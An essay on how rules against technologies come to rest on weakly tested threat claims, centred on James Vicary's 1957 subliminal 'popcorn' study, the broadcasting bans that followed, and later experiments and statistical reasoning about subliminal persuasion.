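# When technology rules target threats with weak empirical support

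## What a threat claim must show before it supports a rule

Governments have often restricted technologies because of dangers that many people believed in but few had tested. They have done this with broadcasting, comic books and video games, and people now make similar arguments about recommender systems (software that chooses and ranks what each user sees in a feed) and artificial intelligence. The standard example is subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or faint to notice consciously. Alarm about it goes back to a 1957 study by the market researcher James Vicary, who never substantiated it. Some countries still forbid subliminal messages on television, and the European Union included a new ban on subliminal techniques in its 2024 AI Act.

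A rule can stay in force long after the study that prompted it has been discredited, because once it is law, nobody has to defend the evidence again unless the law requires a review. Garland (2008) observed in *On the concept of moral panic* that public alarms can leave behind systems of regulation that long outlast them. A rule's survival is therefore no evidence that the threat was real. Discrediting the original study doesn't prove the threat was unreal either, since a claim with one bad study behind it can still be true.

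Judging a rule requires examining the threat model behind it, meaning the account of who or what causes a harm, by what mechanism, to whom and how badly. Many of these accounts are folk threat models, which people believe because they are intuitive or familiar, although nobody has tested them. A folk threat model may well be correct, but it still needs to be tested.

### Five links

A restriction on a technology makes sense only if all of these hold:

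1. People are exposed to the thing in question.
2. The exposure changes what they do or feel.
3. The change is harmful, and large enough to matter.
4. The rule reduces the exposure.
5. It does so at an acceptable cost.

Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for weakness in another. Someone who gives each of the five links an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). Whether a one-in-three chance is enough to act on is a separate question, and it falls under the precautionary principle, the view that lack of scientific certainty is not in itself a reason to postpone protection.

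An invented case shows how the links between a threat claim and a rule can fail. Suppose that language-learning apps for children display a "streak", a count of the days in a row on which the child has practised, and that newspapers report that streaks are costing children sleep. A legislature considers a ban. A survey finds that six in ten twelve-year-olds use such an app, but only two in ten use it in the evening, so the relevant exposure is a third of the headline figure. Researchers then recruit 2,000 evening users and switch the streak off for half of them. The children who keep it sleep four minutes less a night than the others, well short of the fifteen minutes at which sleep doctors in this example start to worry. The ban passes anyway, and the developers replace the streak with a cartoon pet that goes hungry when nobody practises, so exposure stays about the same. Some children stop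 using the app and learn less Spanish.

In a hypothetical hearing before the vote, one witness cites the survey, and the next day's papers report that six in ten children are at risk. An engineer testifies that streaks raise daily use by a tenth. Legislators take this as proof of harm, though it shows only that streaks get children to practise. A third witness has data showing that app users sleep less than other children, which could equally mean that children who can't sleep reach for their phones. All three witnesses have real evidence, but none of it bears on whether a ban would help anyone sleep.

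Debates can go wrong even earlier, when nobody has established that the people involved were exposed to the supposed threat. Stanley Cohen describes such a case in a later introduction to his sociological study *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). After two ten-year-old boys murdered two-year-old James Bulger near Liverpool in 1993, the trial judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation. The press soon reported that the father of one of the boys had rented the horror film *Child's Play 3*, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police officer disclosed that checks on the family homes and rental lists had turned up neither that film nor anything like it. People had been arguing about whether such films make children violent, with no evidence that these boys had seen one.

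### How large is the effect?

The third link needs an effect size, a measure of how large a difference or an association is. Two measures are common in research on media and technology. The first, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals around the average. If the standard deviation of children's sleep is 40 minutes, a loss of four minutes is d = 0.1. The second, r, is a correlation and runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0.1 means that one variable accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the other, and for two groups of equal size it corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

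Such numbers look negligible and often are, but they can matter when many children are affected. Suppose 5 percent of evening users already sleep little enough to worry a doctor, and the streak shifts the whole bell-shaped distribution of sleep down by d = 0.1, an average loss that no parent would notice. The share sleeping that little rises to about 6.1 percent, or eleven more children in every thousand.

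Any estimate is also uncertain, and researchers usually report this as a confidence interval, a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95 percent of such ranges would contain the true value. In the trial of 2,000 children, the interval would run from about half a minute of lost sleep to seven and a half minutes. Readers draw fewer wrong conclusions from intervals than from a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", according to a 2026 systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, though many still overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

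### When a study finds nothing

If the same trial had only 100 children and found the same four minutes, the interval would run from twelve minutes of extra sleep to twenty minutes of lost sleep. Because that range includes zero, a company spokesman could truthfully report that the trial found no significant effect. But the range also includes the doctors' fifteen minutes, so a trial this small is not very informative.

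A trial too small to detect an effect cannot show that the effect is absent. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, though a calculation had shown it needed 1,800. It had a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack reached statistical significance, but together the trials showed a 22 percent cut in deaths. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because they had read most of those trials as failures.

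Altman and Bland applied the point to public health. They listed violence on television and the possible spread of "mad cow" disease from cattle among the dangers that people were then dismissing for lack of evidence. Seven months later, the British government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human disease.

Researchers can provide evidence that an effect is absent, but they must name in advance the smallest effect they would care about and then show that the data rule out anything that large. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, work through a fictional trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. The two groups differ by about 2 points on a 100-point pain scale, which is not statistically significant. That alone does not settle whether meditation helps. But patients do not notice a change smaller than 9 points, and the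 whole confidence interval falls well inside that limit, so the investigators may act as if meditation makes no meaningful difference. By the same reasoning, the streak trial with 2,000 children is evidence against a loss of fifteen minutes.

Whether the trial is reassuring depends largely on who picks the fifteen-minute threshold. A legislator who cares about the eleven extra children per thousand would set it far lower, and the same trial would then offer no reassurance. Researchers can use statistics to test a threshold once someone has chosen it, but the choice is partly a judgement about whose harm counts.

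### Three ways of getting evidence

A randomised experiment assigns exposure by chance, so the groups differ, luck aside, only in the exposure. This makes it the best available test of whether the exposure changes anything. But if app streaks matter mainly because classmates compare them, switching them off for scattered individuals will miss most of the effect. An experiment on an app also does not directly test the effects of a law.

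For laws, researchers mostly rely on natural experiments. *Natural Experiments*, an overview of the method in public health, defines these as events outside the researcher's control that divide a population into exposed and unexposed groups. If one province bans streaks and its neighbour does not, researchers can test the fourth link by comparing how many children in each use apps with streaks, or with substitutes such as the hungry pet, before and after the ban. Comparing the children's sleep over the same period then shows whether the ban helped them. The main risk is selective exposure. Parents in the province that banned streaks may have already begun to police bedtimes, in which case sleep would have improved there without the law.

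With either design, preregistration stops researchers from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that showed an effect, because they publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. In twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, at the usual 5 percent error rate, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64 percent.

### Hoaxes, untested claims, contested literatures and small effects

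People call the evidence for a threat "weak" in at least four different situations, and the right response differs in each. One is a hoax, in which someone invented or misreported the data. Exposing the hoax removes the evidence but leaves the underlying idea untested, as it was before.

A claim is untested if nobody has checked it in a way that could have shown it to be false. Untested claims can do great damage. In the early 1990s, the belief that organised groups were abusing children in satanic rituals took hold in Britain. Garland judges that this belief rested entirely on unsubstantiated claims, and he wrote in 2008 that people were still in prison because of it.

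A contested literature has many studies but no agreement. Research on social media is a current example. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that observational studies often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to yield small, conflicting or null results. Reviewers commonly side with the trials and call the concern overstated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object to this, and the blind spots of experiments give their objection some support. Another study of the same kind is unlikely to help, because the disagreement is about which kind of study to believe.

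Once a small effect has been well tested, its size is no longer in dispute. People may still disagree about whether it matters, whether a rule would reduce it and what the rule would cost, but another experiment on whether it exists would waste money. Opponents of a rule often describe a small effect as no effect, while supporters describe it as proof of the threat. Neither description addresses whether an effect of that size matters.

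### Why untested claims spread, and why they return

Cohen's book is the classic account of how alarm builds, based on Britain's reaction in the 1960s to seaside disturbances by two youth groups, the Mods and Rockers. In what he called a moral panic, some condition or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take up positions, and accredited experts offer diagnoses. The panic then fades or changes, sometimes leaving new laws behind. Cohen thought that panics treat an untypical case as the model for a whole category, so a theory based on too few cases is applied too widely.

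People often fear new technology. Socrates complained that writing would ruin the memories of the young. According to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a 2023 study, people in every period have tended to think the young are in decline and to look for the cause among recent changes. The study also reports that personal experience with a technology weakens the belief that it corrupts youth. If so, the generation that writes the rules is badly placed to judge the threat from technology it did not grow up with.

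The psychologist Amy Orben describes the pattern as a loop in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). The paper begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who in 1941 studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. The number of radio sets in American hands had grown from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. In Orben's account, a society first becomes worried about a new technology. Politicians gain credit by sharing the worry and ask scientists to resolve it. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the technology as a whole harms children as a whole, and only slowly reach better ones about which uses affect which children. A newer technology arrives before they have an answer, and the cycle restarts.

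On Orben's view, people stop worrying about radio or comics when something else to worry about arrives, even if nobody has settled whether the original claim was true. No stage of this cycle prompts anyone to re-examine the resulting rules, which helps explain how a rule can remain law after its evidence has failed and the public has lost interest. Orben's recommendations for researchers include naming the particular use and population under study, reporting the effect size and why it matters, and preregistering studies.

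Past panics about technology are a poor guide to how likely a current alarm is to be justified, because alarms that prove justified are no longer counted as panics. Radio addiction is remembered as a panic, for example, but mad cow disease is not. People who would rather not be regulated can still cite past panics as a reason to dismiss new concerns. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a 2026 paper, makes a more cautious version of this argument about artificial intelligence. It argues that cameras, drones and wearable devices each went through a "privacy panic cycle" before people got used to them, and that some present concerns about AI may fade likewise. Perhaps they will, but people can also get used to something that is harming them.

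Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic does not imply that it doesn't exist. He thought one could often show that a reaction was out of proportion, for instance by comparing a claim that bogus asylum seekers are "flooding" a country with a count of a few hundred. But this requires an actual count, and the label alone is not evidence. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown and set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found a great deal of it and wrote a book to raise the alarm instead.

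Orben's emphasis has also shifted. In a later *Science* article, summarised by the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University argue that technology companies exploit the slowness of research to resist regulation, while obstructing access to the data that would speed it up. Matias said some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial resources into safety research without certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

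## How the 1957 popcorn hoax led to rules against subliminal advertising

On 12 September 1957, James Vicary held a press conference in New York to launch the Subliminal Projection Company. The firm would sell a device that flashed advertisements onto a cinema screen too briefly for anyone to notice. As proof that it worked, Vicary described a six-week test at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. Every five seconds during the film, the device had projected either "Eat popcorn" or "Drink Coca-Cola" for 1/3,000 of a second. He said that 45,699 people had attended, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5 percent and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1 percent. *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) takes these figures from a history of the subject by Charles Acland. The percentages match those in the trade paper *Advertising Age* in 1957, which Saegert quotes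 in *Advertising, Subliminal*.

Vicary never published the study or gave anyone the means to check his claims. The *Wall Street Journal*, in a report reprinted by Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, compared the increases with the cinema's "usual sales", but Vicary did not say what usual sales were. He also did not describe a control group, such as a second cinema showing the same film without the messages. As Saegert points out, the weather, the day of the week or the make-up of the audience could also have affected sales. An attendance of 45,699 over six weeks is nearly 1,100 people a day, and Acland suspects that the number was a "wild estimate". According to *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992), one of the most detailed accounts of the study appeared in a magazine for junior-high-school pupils.

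Later writers had no original report to consult, and they got various details wrong. The *Wall Street Journal* was already reporting a 57.7 percent rise in popcorn sales. B&T, an Australian trade magazine that reprinted a BBC article by Phil Tinline, attributes the large increase to Coca-Cola and the small one to popcorn. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* says each flash lasted three milliseconds, nine times what Vicary claimed. A University of Washington press release, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), places the event at a drive-in at Fort Dix.

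### What Vicary admitted

Advertisers and psychologists doubted the claim from the start. In 1958 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, pressed Vicary for his data and procedures but did not get a usable account of either. Pratkanis also describes how Henry Link, president of the Psychological Corporation, a testing firm, challenged Vicary to repeat the test under controlled conditions and independent supervision. The repeat produced no change in purchases of popcorn or Coca-Cola.

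The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation ran its own trial in 1958, flashing "Phone Now" 352 times during a popular Sunday-night programme. Telephone use did not go up. When the broadcaster invited viewers to guess the message, nearly 500 wrote in and none got it right. Almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty, presumably because they had heard about the popcorn experiment.

In a 1962 interview with *Advertising Age*, Vicary said that his company had done only the research it needed to file for a patent, and that he had "a small amount of data", which was "too small to be meaningful". He added that the company should not have used it for promotion. He also joked that all he had accomplished was to put a new word into common usage, as quoted in Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine.

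Many writers report a fuller confession. Vokey, in *Subliminal Messages*, writes that Vicary admitted to having "made the whole thing up". Pratkanis writes that Vicary announced the study was a fabrication, meant to win customers for a failing business. But in the words that both of them quote, Vicary refers to having a small amount of data, and he admits neither to inventing the sales figures nor to skipping the test. Tinline reports that the cinema's manager told the trade paper *Motion Picture Daily* that the messages had made no difference to sales, which suggests that Vicary did run some kind of test in Fort Lee.

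Calling it a hoax rests on inference, though a strong one. A six-week test on 45,699 people would not have left Vicary with too little data to be meaningful, so either the test was far smaller than he claimed or he made up its results. Either way, he misled the reporters. The evidence supports saying that he announced results he did not have, but not that the experiment never took place. The University of Washington release went further still and presented new laboratory work as confirmation that Vicary had concocted a hoax. Laboratory work can show that his messages were unlikely to sell popcorn, but it can't establish what he did in a cinema in 1957.

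### The rules and the evidence at the time

| Date | Rule | Force | Evidence by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | US broadcasters' association asks stations not to use the technique | Voluntary | Vicary's announcement, without data |
| June 1958 | The association forbids it | Industry rule | Still no data from Vicary |
| 1964 | Television Act, Britain | Statute | Vicary had conceded that his data meant nothing |
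| 24 January 1974 | Public notice by the US broadcasting regulator | Policy statement | One 1970 study reporting an effect, which later failed to replicate |
| 1989 | EU broadcasting directive, Article 10 | Binding on member states | Reviews that found no good evidence of persuasion |
| 2010 | EU Audiovisual Media Services Directive, Article 9 | Binding on member states | Laboratory reports of brief effects on people who were already thirsty |

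In October 1957 William Dawson, a Republican congressman from Utah, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, to investigate what he called the "secret pitch". Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that about 20 members of Congress had written to the FCC by 11 November. Its chairman, John Doerfer, replied that the law barred it from censoring broadcasts, though it could review a station's overall programming when the station's licence came up for renewal. He doubted that the FCC had complete jurisdiction. Some FCC engineers doubted that Vicary's device could work on television, because a television half-frame lasted 1/30 of a second, a hundred times longer than his flashes. Vicary said he had solved this problem but declined to explain how.

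That same month the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters asked its 300 member stations to hold off on subliminal advertising while it considered the matter. The FCC put out a notice recommending caution.

On 13 January 1958 Vicary demonstrated the technique in Washington to FCC commissioners, members of Congress and then the press. Motion Picture Daily's *FCC Shown Subliminal* (1958) reported that the three major television networks had already banned it. The flashes now lasted a twentieth of a second, 150 times longer than the ones he had described in September, but none of the observers saw them. Senator Charles Potter said he thought he wanted a hot dog. A trade magazine quoted in Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes* remarked that the officials had gone to see something invisible, had not seen it, and seemed satisfied. A four-minute screening could not have shown whether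 the technique sold anything. Four months after claiming to have raised popcorn sales by more than half, Vicary now called it "a very weak persuader", according to Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares*.

He also proposed requiring stations to announce beforehand that a programme contained subliminal messages, show viewers the message at visible speed, and repeat the announcement at the end. Under such a rule, researchers could have compared sales in places where stations used the technique with sales in places where they did not. Instead, the broadcasters' association banned the technique in June 1958, and whether it worked then mattered much less in practice.

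Britain's statutory ban came later than retellings usually suggest. According to *Scientific American*, the United Kingdom, Australia and the American broadcasters all banned the technique "sight unseen". But the first Television Act, passed in 1954, predates the scare, and the ban appears in the Television Act 1964, two years after Vicary's interview. The British legislators who first passed it could therefore have known that the popcorn study was worthless. The 1964 Act required the regulator of commercial television to keep out any device that used very brief images, or other means, to influence viewers without their awareness. Parliament has kept the ban in later broadcasting laws, including the Communications Act 2003, which covers techniques that might influence people "without their being aware, or fully aware, of what has occurred".

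Interest revived in the United States in 1973, when a former professor, Wilson Bryan Key, published *Subliminal Seduction*. Key claimed that advertisers hid sexual words and images in pictures of things like ice cubes and crackers. That Christmas, viewers complained that a television advertisement for a children's game called Husker-Du flashed the words "Get it". The advertisement did contain the subliminal message. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law-review note from the early 1980s, reports that the company blamed an over-eager young man at the production house. The book and the advertisement both fed the alarm, and on 24 January 1974 the FCC issued a public notice calling subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest.

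Congress has passed no law against subliminal advertising in broadcasting, although many people believe that a statute forbids it, and Dawson tried for months without success to get the FCC to act. The entry in the federal broadcasting regulations, the FCC's *Subliminal perception* (1979), consists of cross-references to the 1974 notice and a 1977 information bulletin. Pratkanis writes that the FCC responded to Vicary by ruling that a station could lose its licence for using the technique, but Vokey notes that the FCC passed no such regulation and argued that the matter belonged to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. Under the 1974 notice, a station risks trouble when it seeks to renew its licence. The closest thing to an outright federal ban is a Treasury regulation that covers only advertisements for alcohol.

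Fifteen years after the FCC notice, Article 10 of the European Union's 1989 directive on television broadcasting provided that "Advertising shall not use subliminal techniques." Article 9 of the current Audiovisual Media Services Directive extends the ban to all "audiovisual commercial communications", including those in on-demand services, and a 2018 amendment added video-sharing platforms. Neither directive defines "subliminal". Also in 1989, Sharon Beatty and Del Hawkins published a failed attempt to repeat a widely cited 1970 finding by Hawkins, and the original claim was withdrawn, as Saegert recounts.

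### Did the bans rest on the study?

Vicary's announcement started the process, although Vance Packard's bestseller about advertisers' use of psychology, *The Hidden Persuaders*, had come out a few months earlier. Rogers and Smith, in *Public Perceptions of Subliminal Advertising*, credit Packard with popularising the phrase "subthreshold effects" before anyone spoke of subliminal advertising. (*Scientific American* wrongly reports that the book describes Vicary's claims in detail; it was published before he made them.) No broadcaster adopted a rule in response to Packard, but the stations' association acted within weeks of Vicary's press conference, so without it there would probably have been no rule in 1957.

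The announcement mainly convinced people that the technique existed. Almost everyone who called for a ban argued from what the technique might do rather than from the sales figures, so a smaller reported rise in popcorn sales would have worried them nearly as much. Dawson said that the method, if successful, would be "made to order" for a totalitarian government. Citizens who complained to the Federal Trade Commission feared that someone would use it to "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies. The editor Norman Cousins asked why, if it worked for popcorn, it would not work for politicians. Packard had prepared people to believe that advertisers could reach the unconscious, and the Cold War led them to imagine what an enemy might do with that power.

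Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, attributes the depth of the fear to the paranoid intellectual climate of the United States at the time. Acland reads it as unease about the power of new media. Neither explanation is easy to test. In May 1958 a survey by the Yale researcher Ralph Haber found that about 42 percent of respondents had heard of subliminal advertising. Half of those thought it ethical, and 69 percent said they would watch programmes that used it. Haber thought the general public was less frightened than intellectuals were.

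Broadcasters had a commercial reason to drop the technique whether or not it worked. In a November 1957 memo, they warned that "a very serious problem is the reaction of the public", and Elliston reports that they also raised the danger to advertisers' credibility. Stations depended on advertising and on the public's tolerance of it, and nobody had shown them that hidden messages would make money.

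By 1974 the FCC's position no longer depended on whether subliminal messages worked. "Whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive," it wrote. It treated the attempt to bypass viewers' awareness as wrong in itself, much as attempted fraud is wrong even if the victim keeps his money. Saegert suggests that the public objects for a similar reason, since people hate the idea of acting without the experience of choosing to act. If that is the reason for the ban, exposing Vicary's hoax did not weaken the case for it.

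It is hard to say where such a principle stops. In an experiment described in *Scientific American*, shoppers in a British supermarket chose French wine more often when French accordion music was playing, and few could say afterwards whether they had heard any music. Few people would want to make that kind of unnoticed influence illegal, so a ban on brief flashes but not background music needs a further reason to treat them differently. One possible reason is that shoppers can notice the music if they pay attention, while viewers cannot notice a truly subliminal flash. Another is that flashes are more powerful, but the evidence for that was poor.

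### Why nobody repealed them

A ban attracts opponents when it costs somebody money, and in 1958 the obvious opponent was Vicary. He welcomed regulation but said he would fight an outright ban as far as the Supreme Court. His company soon went out of business, and nobody replaced him as an opponent. Martha Rogers and Christine Seiler surveyed advertising practitioners, clients and media specialists in 1994 and concluded that the industry did not use subliminal advertising. The industry had even less reason to defend the practice because it was tired of being accused of it. Its main association ran newspaper advertisements mocking people who searched for breasts in ice cubes.

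Messaris goes too far when he guesses that nobody has been exposed to subliminal advertising since Fort Lee. He argues that a single frame of American television lasts 1/30 of a second, long enough for viewers to notice a flash. But observers in Washington missed flashes of 1/20 of a second, and a faint image laid over the picture can escape notice for longer than a bright one. Stations in Maine and Indiana broadcast hidden messages in the late 1950s, and the Husker-Du advertisement also aired. Still, the exposure was tiny, and almost nobody wanted to do what a repeal would have allowed.

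The people who did make money from subliminal messages sold them where the broadcasting rules did not apply. By the early 1980s an engineer named Hal Becker was charging shops $4,800 a year for a machine that mixed lines such as "I will not steal" into the background music. By 1992 Americans were spending more than $50 million a year on tapes that promised to raise self-esteem or improve memory with subliminal messages. When Pratkanis asked a manufacturer of such tapes for evidence that they worked, the man was surprised that a psychologist had to ask and cited the popcorn study.

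Public belief also gave legislators no reason to revisit the rules. Pratkanis reports that 41 percent of Americans had heard of subliminal advertising in 1958 and 81 percent by the early 1980s. More than two-thirds of those who knew the term thought that subliminal advertising sold products. Vicary's interview had drawn far less attention than his press conference. Advertisers had not asked for repeal, and a politician who proposed it would have had to defend what most voters understood as mind control.

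Legislators in Britain and the EU also renewed the bans whenever they rewrote their broadcasting law, by copying the old clause into the new text. The rules came up so rarely that no dispute forced legislators to look at the evidence. A dispute in the United States in 2000 was over a political advertisement, a Republican television spot that briefly showed the letters "RATS", part of the word "bureaucrats", in a segment about Al Gore. George W. Bush said it was an accident, and stations quickly dropped the advertisement. Senators Ron Wyden and John Breaux asked the FCC for an immediate review, and its Enforcement Bureau replied with a letter.

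## What experiments have found about subliminal persuasion

British and European legislators had decades of experiments to consult when they renewed their bans on subliminal advertising. The experiments test three claims that people often confuse: that people process words or images they do not notice, that a hidden message can nudge a choice made moments later in a laboratory, and that hidden messages change what people buy or do in ordinary life. The third claim matters most for the bans.

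Psychologists have good evidence that people take in more than they can report, although they disagree about how much of this happens with no awareness at all. The evidence that subliminal messages can nudge people in the laboratory is thin and conflicting, and nobody has produced sound evidence that they change what people buy. The tests outside the laboratory found no effect, but most were too crude to rule out a small one.

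### What people take in without noticing

Whether a message counts as subliminal depends on how researchers test awareness. Vokey distinguishes two thresholds. Below the subjective threshold, people say they saw nothing and feel they are guessing. Below the objective threshold, which is lower, they do no better than chance when asked whether a word appeared.

Between the two thresholds, people who believe they are guessing still answer correctly more often than chance. In 1884 Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested whether they could detect tiny differences in pressure on their own fingertips, and they were right well above chance even when convinced they were guessing. In 1898 Boris Sidis showed people cards from so far away that they saw only a blur, yet they named the character on the card more often than chance. Researchers have found similar results ever since. Vokey doubts that these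 results show unconscious perception, because a cautious person may say "just guessing" when not completely sure. Below the objective threshold, he finds no compelling evidence that a message's content affects anyone, and he places Vicary's flashes of 1/3,000 of a second well below it.

In the 1990s, Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues developed a more exacting laboratory method, which they called the "subliminal sandwich". They flashed a word between strings of meaningless letters, which hid it from view, and then asked volunteers to sort a visible word, for instance as a male or a female name. In tests on more than 300 people, the hidden word influenced the response to the visible one, an effect psychologists call priming. But the effect lasted perhaps a tenth of a second, according to the University of Washington.

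Some published findings of unconscious priming are probably false. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) reports an experiment on whether a hidden word affects responses to a word related in meaning. The researchers varied how long the hidden word stayed on screen and found that their conclusion depended on how they analysed the data. One common practice, post-hoc selection, is to test everyone's awareness and then keep only data from people who seem not to have seen the word.

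An invented example shows why this misleads. Suppose 100 volunteers can all see the hidden words slightly, well enough to identify 55 percent of them when guessing would give 50 percent. Each takes a 40-question awareness test. About 32 of them will get half or fewer right by chance. A researcher who keeps those 32 as "unaware" will measure the influence of words that all of them partly saw.

Small samples add to the problem. A short awareness test on a few people will often miss real awareness, and researchers may then take "not significant" as proof that nobody saw the words. Altman and Bland described the same mistake in drug trials, where it hid real benefits. In subliminal experiments, it can lead researchers to report an unconscious effect that does not exist. The 2024 paper recommends larger samples, a direct comparison between the prime's influence and people's ability to see it,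 and Bayesian tests, which can measure how strongly the data support the absence of awareness. It says that many past experiments, including those by the same researchers, fall short of these standards.

### Choices made moments later

Unnoticed exposure can make people like something more. In a 1980 experiment that others have reproduced, William Kunst-Wilson and Robert Zajonc flashed octagons too fast for viewers to make out. A few minutes later, the viewers preferred those octagons to shapes that had not appeared. But Brannon and Brock point out in *The Subliminal Persuasion Controversy* that an advertiser needs people to buy popcorn as well as like the word "popcorn."

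By the mid-1990s, nine reviews had considered whether subliminal advertising works, and they had split five to four against it. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, tried to resolve the disagreement by combining 23 results from nine articles, giving more weight to the more precise results. All 23 concerned choices or preferences between products. Later writers usually quote a correlation of about r = 0.06 from this analysis, which corresponds to a d of about 0.12, or to 53 percent of one group choosing the product against 47 percent of the other.

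Trappey got that figure only after removing two results. All 23 give d = 0.0045, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.07, which is practically zero. The two removed results came from a 1987 study of sexual images hidden in pictures of products, and in both the hidden image seemed to put people off (d = −0.31 and −0.41). Trappey removed them because they differed too much from the rest, without identifying any flaw in how the study was run. Removing them was bound to make the technique look more effective.

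The estimates are also less precise than they look. One article supplied ten of the 23 results, apparently all from the same 106 people, and the 1987 study supplied four from what seems to be a single group of 425. Trappey's total of 3,565 participants counts these people once for each result, and counting each person only once gives about 1,340.

The effect Trappey reported disappears when the two omitted results are included, which is a better reason to discount it than its size. Trappey called the effect negligible, but a difference of 53 percent against 47 would be worth a lot of money to a soft-drink company, and Trappey's own comparisons rank it above the effect of aspirin on heart attacks (r = 0.03).

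*Beyond Vicary's fantasies* (Karremans, Stroebe and Claus, 2006), a Dutch study, provides the strongest modern evidence for a laboratory effect. The researchers flashed the words "Lipton Ice" 25 times, for 23 milliseconds each, while participants did a visual detection task. A control group was shown a meaningless string, "Npeic Tol". Participants then made a hypothetical choice between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. Thirstier people were more likely to choose Lipton Ice in the group shown the brand name, but not in the control group. In a second experiment, the researchers gave half the participants a salty candy to make them thirsty, and again only thirsty people responded to the brand name.

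According to *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues, 2009), several psychologists had argued that a hidden message can work only on someone who already has the relevant need, and Vicary had assumed so in 1958. The researchers extended the idea from thirst to tiredness. Their 64 participants played a computer game while one of two invented logos flashed for 10 milliseconds at a time. During breaks, the players could eat dextrose pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Tired players ate more pills from the bowl with the logo that had flashed, but rested players did not.

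This experiment improved on the Dutch ones by measuring what people ate instead of what they said they would drink, and by testing whether the players themselves could pick out the hidden logo. Karremans and colleagues had checked awareness in separate participants, although some people can identify words flashed for only 17 milliseconds.

Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, ran a similar test online with 140 Americans. Those shown "Red Bull" rated their likelihood of ordering one at 3.4 on a seven-point scale, against 2.6 for those shown "Lde Ublr" (about d = 0.39). The effect appeared only in people with a taste for risk and excitement. The flashes lasted 33 milliseconds, but the team could not control their exact timing on participants' own computers, and it checked awareness only by asking people whether they had noticed the words. Elgendi, Kumar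 and colleagues (2018) note in *Subliminal Priming* that some people can detect faces shown for 33 milliseconds, so a few participants may have partly seen the brand name.

Each of these teams found its effect under a different condition (thirst, tiredness or a personality trait). Bustin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who were not thirsty drank more water after the researchers subliminally paired drinking with pleasant words. All of these conditions could really matter, but testing many subgroups or measuring many outcomes will turn up some effects by chance.

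Research on a better-known finding followed a similar pattern. The psychologist John Bargh reported that students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The words were visible, so the effect was not subliminal. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), several later papers did not reproduce this result and presented the failure as a discovery about when the effect occurs. Large preregistered studies then mostly failed to find the effect.

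The psychologist Lynn Huestegge tried to reproduce the thirst finding in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* In the first experiment, 230 participants, some of whom had been made thirsty, were subliminally shown either a well-known drink brand or a comparable non-word. Some of the results hinted that the brand name influenced their choices. The second experiment, with 146 participants, used only the thirsty condition and tried to make people as thirsty as possible. The hidden brand had no effect on what they chose.

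### How many people a test needs

The power of a study is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To reach that when comparing two equal groups at the usual 5 percent error rate, they need roughly 16/d² people in each group, where d is the effect size in standard deviations.

Trappey's r of 0.06 corresponds to a d of 0.12, for which the formula 16/d² gives about 1,100 people per group. If Huestegge split the 146 thirsty participants evenly, each group had 73, which is enough to detect only an effect of about d = 0.47. An effect that large would mean about 62 percent of one group picking the brand against 38 percent of the other. If the true effect were d = 0.12, the experiment had only about an 11 percent chance of a significant result.

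Huestegge's second experiment is evidence against a large effect in thirsty people, but it doesn't rule out a tiny one. The first experiment was even weaker on the central question of whether a hidden brand name works better on thirsty people, because answering it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. With 230 people spread evenly over four groups, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between those differences only if the gap were about d = 0.75 or larger.

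Low power also inflates reported effects. In a study the size of Bustin's, with about 70 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.33 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.12, every significant result in the expected direction would be at least 2.7 times too large. Journals that mostly publish significant results would then publish effects several times too large, and later researchers would base their sample sizes on them.

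### Tests on the public

An effect as large as the one Vicary announced would have been easy to confirm. If one cinemagoer in five normally buys popcorn, a rise of almost 58 percent would make it nearly one in three. A test with about 230 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, and a single cinema could have run it in a weekend.

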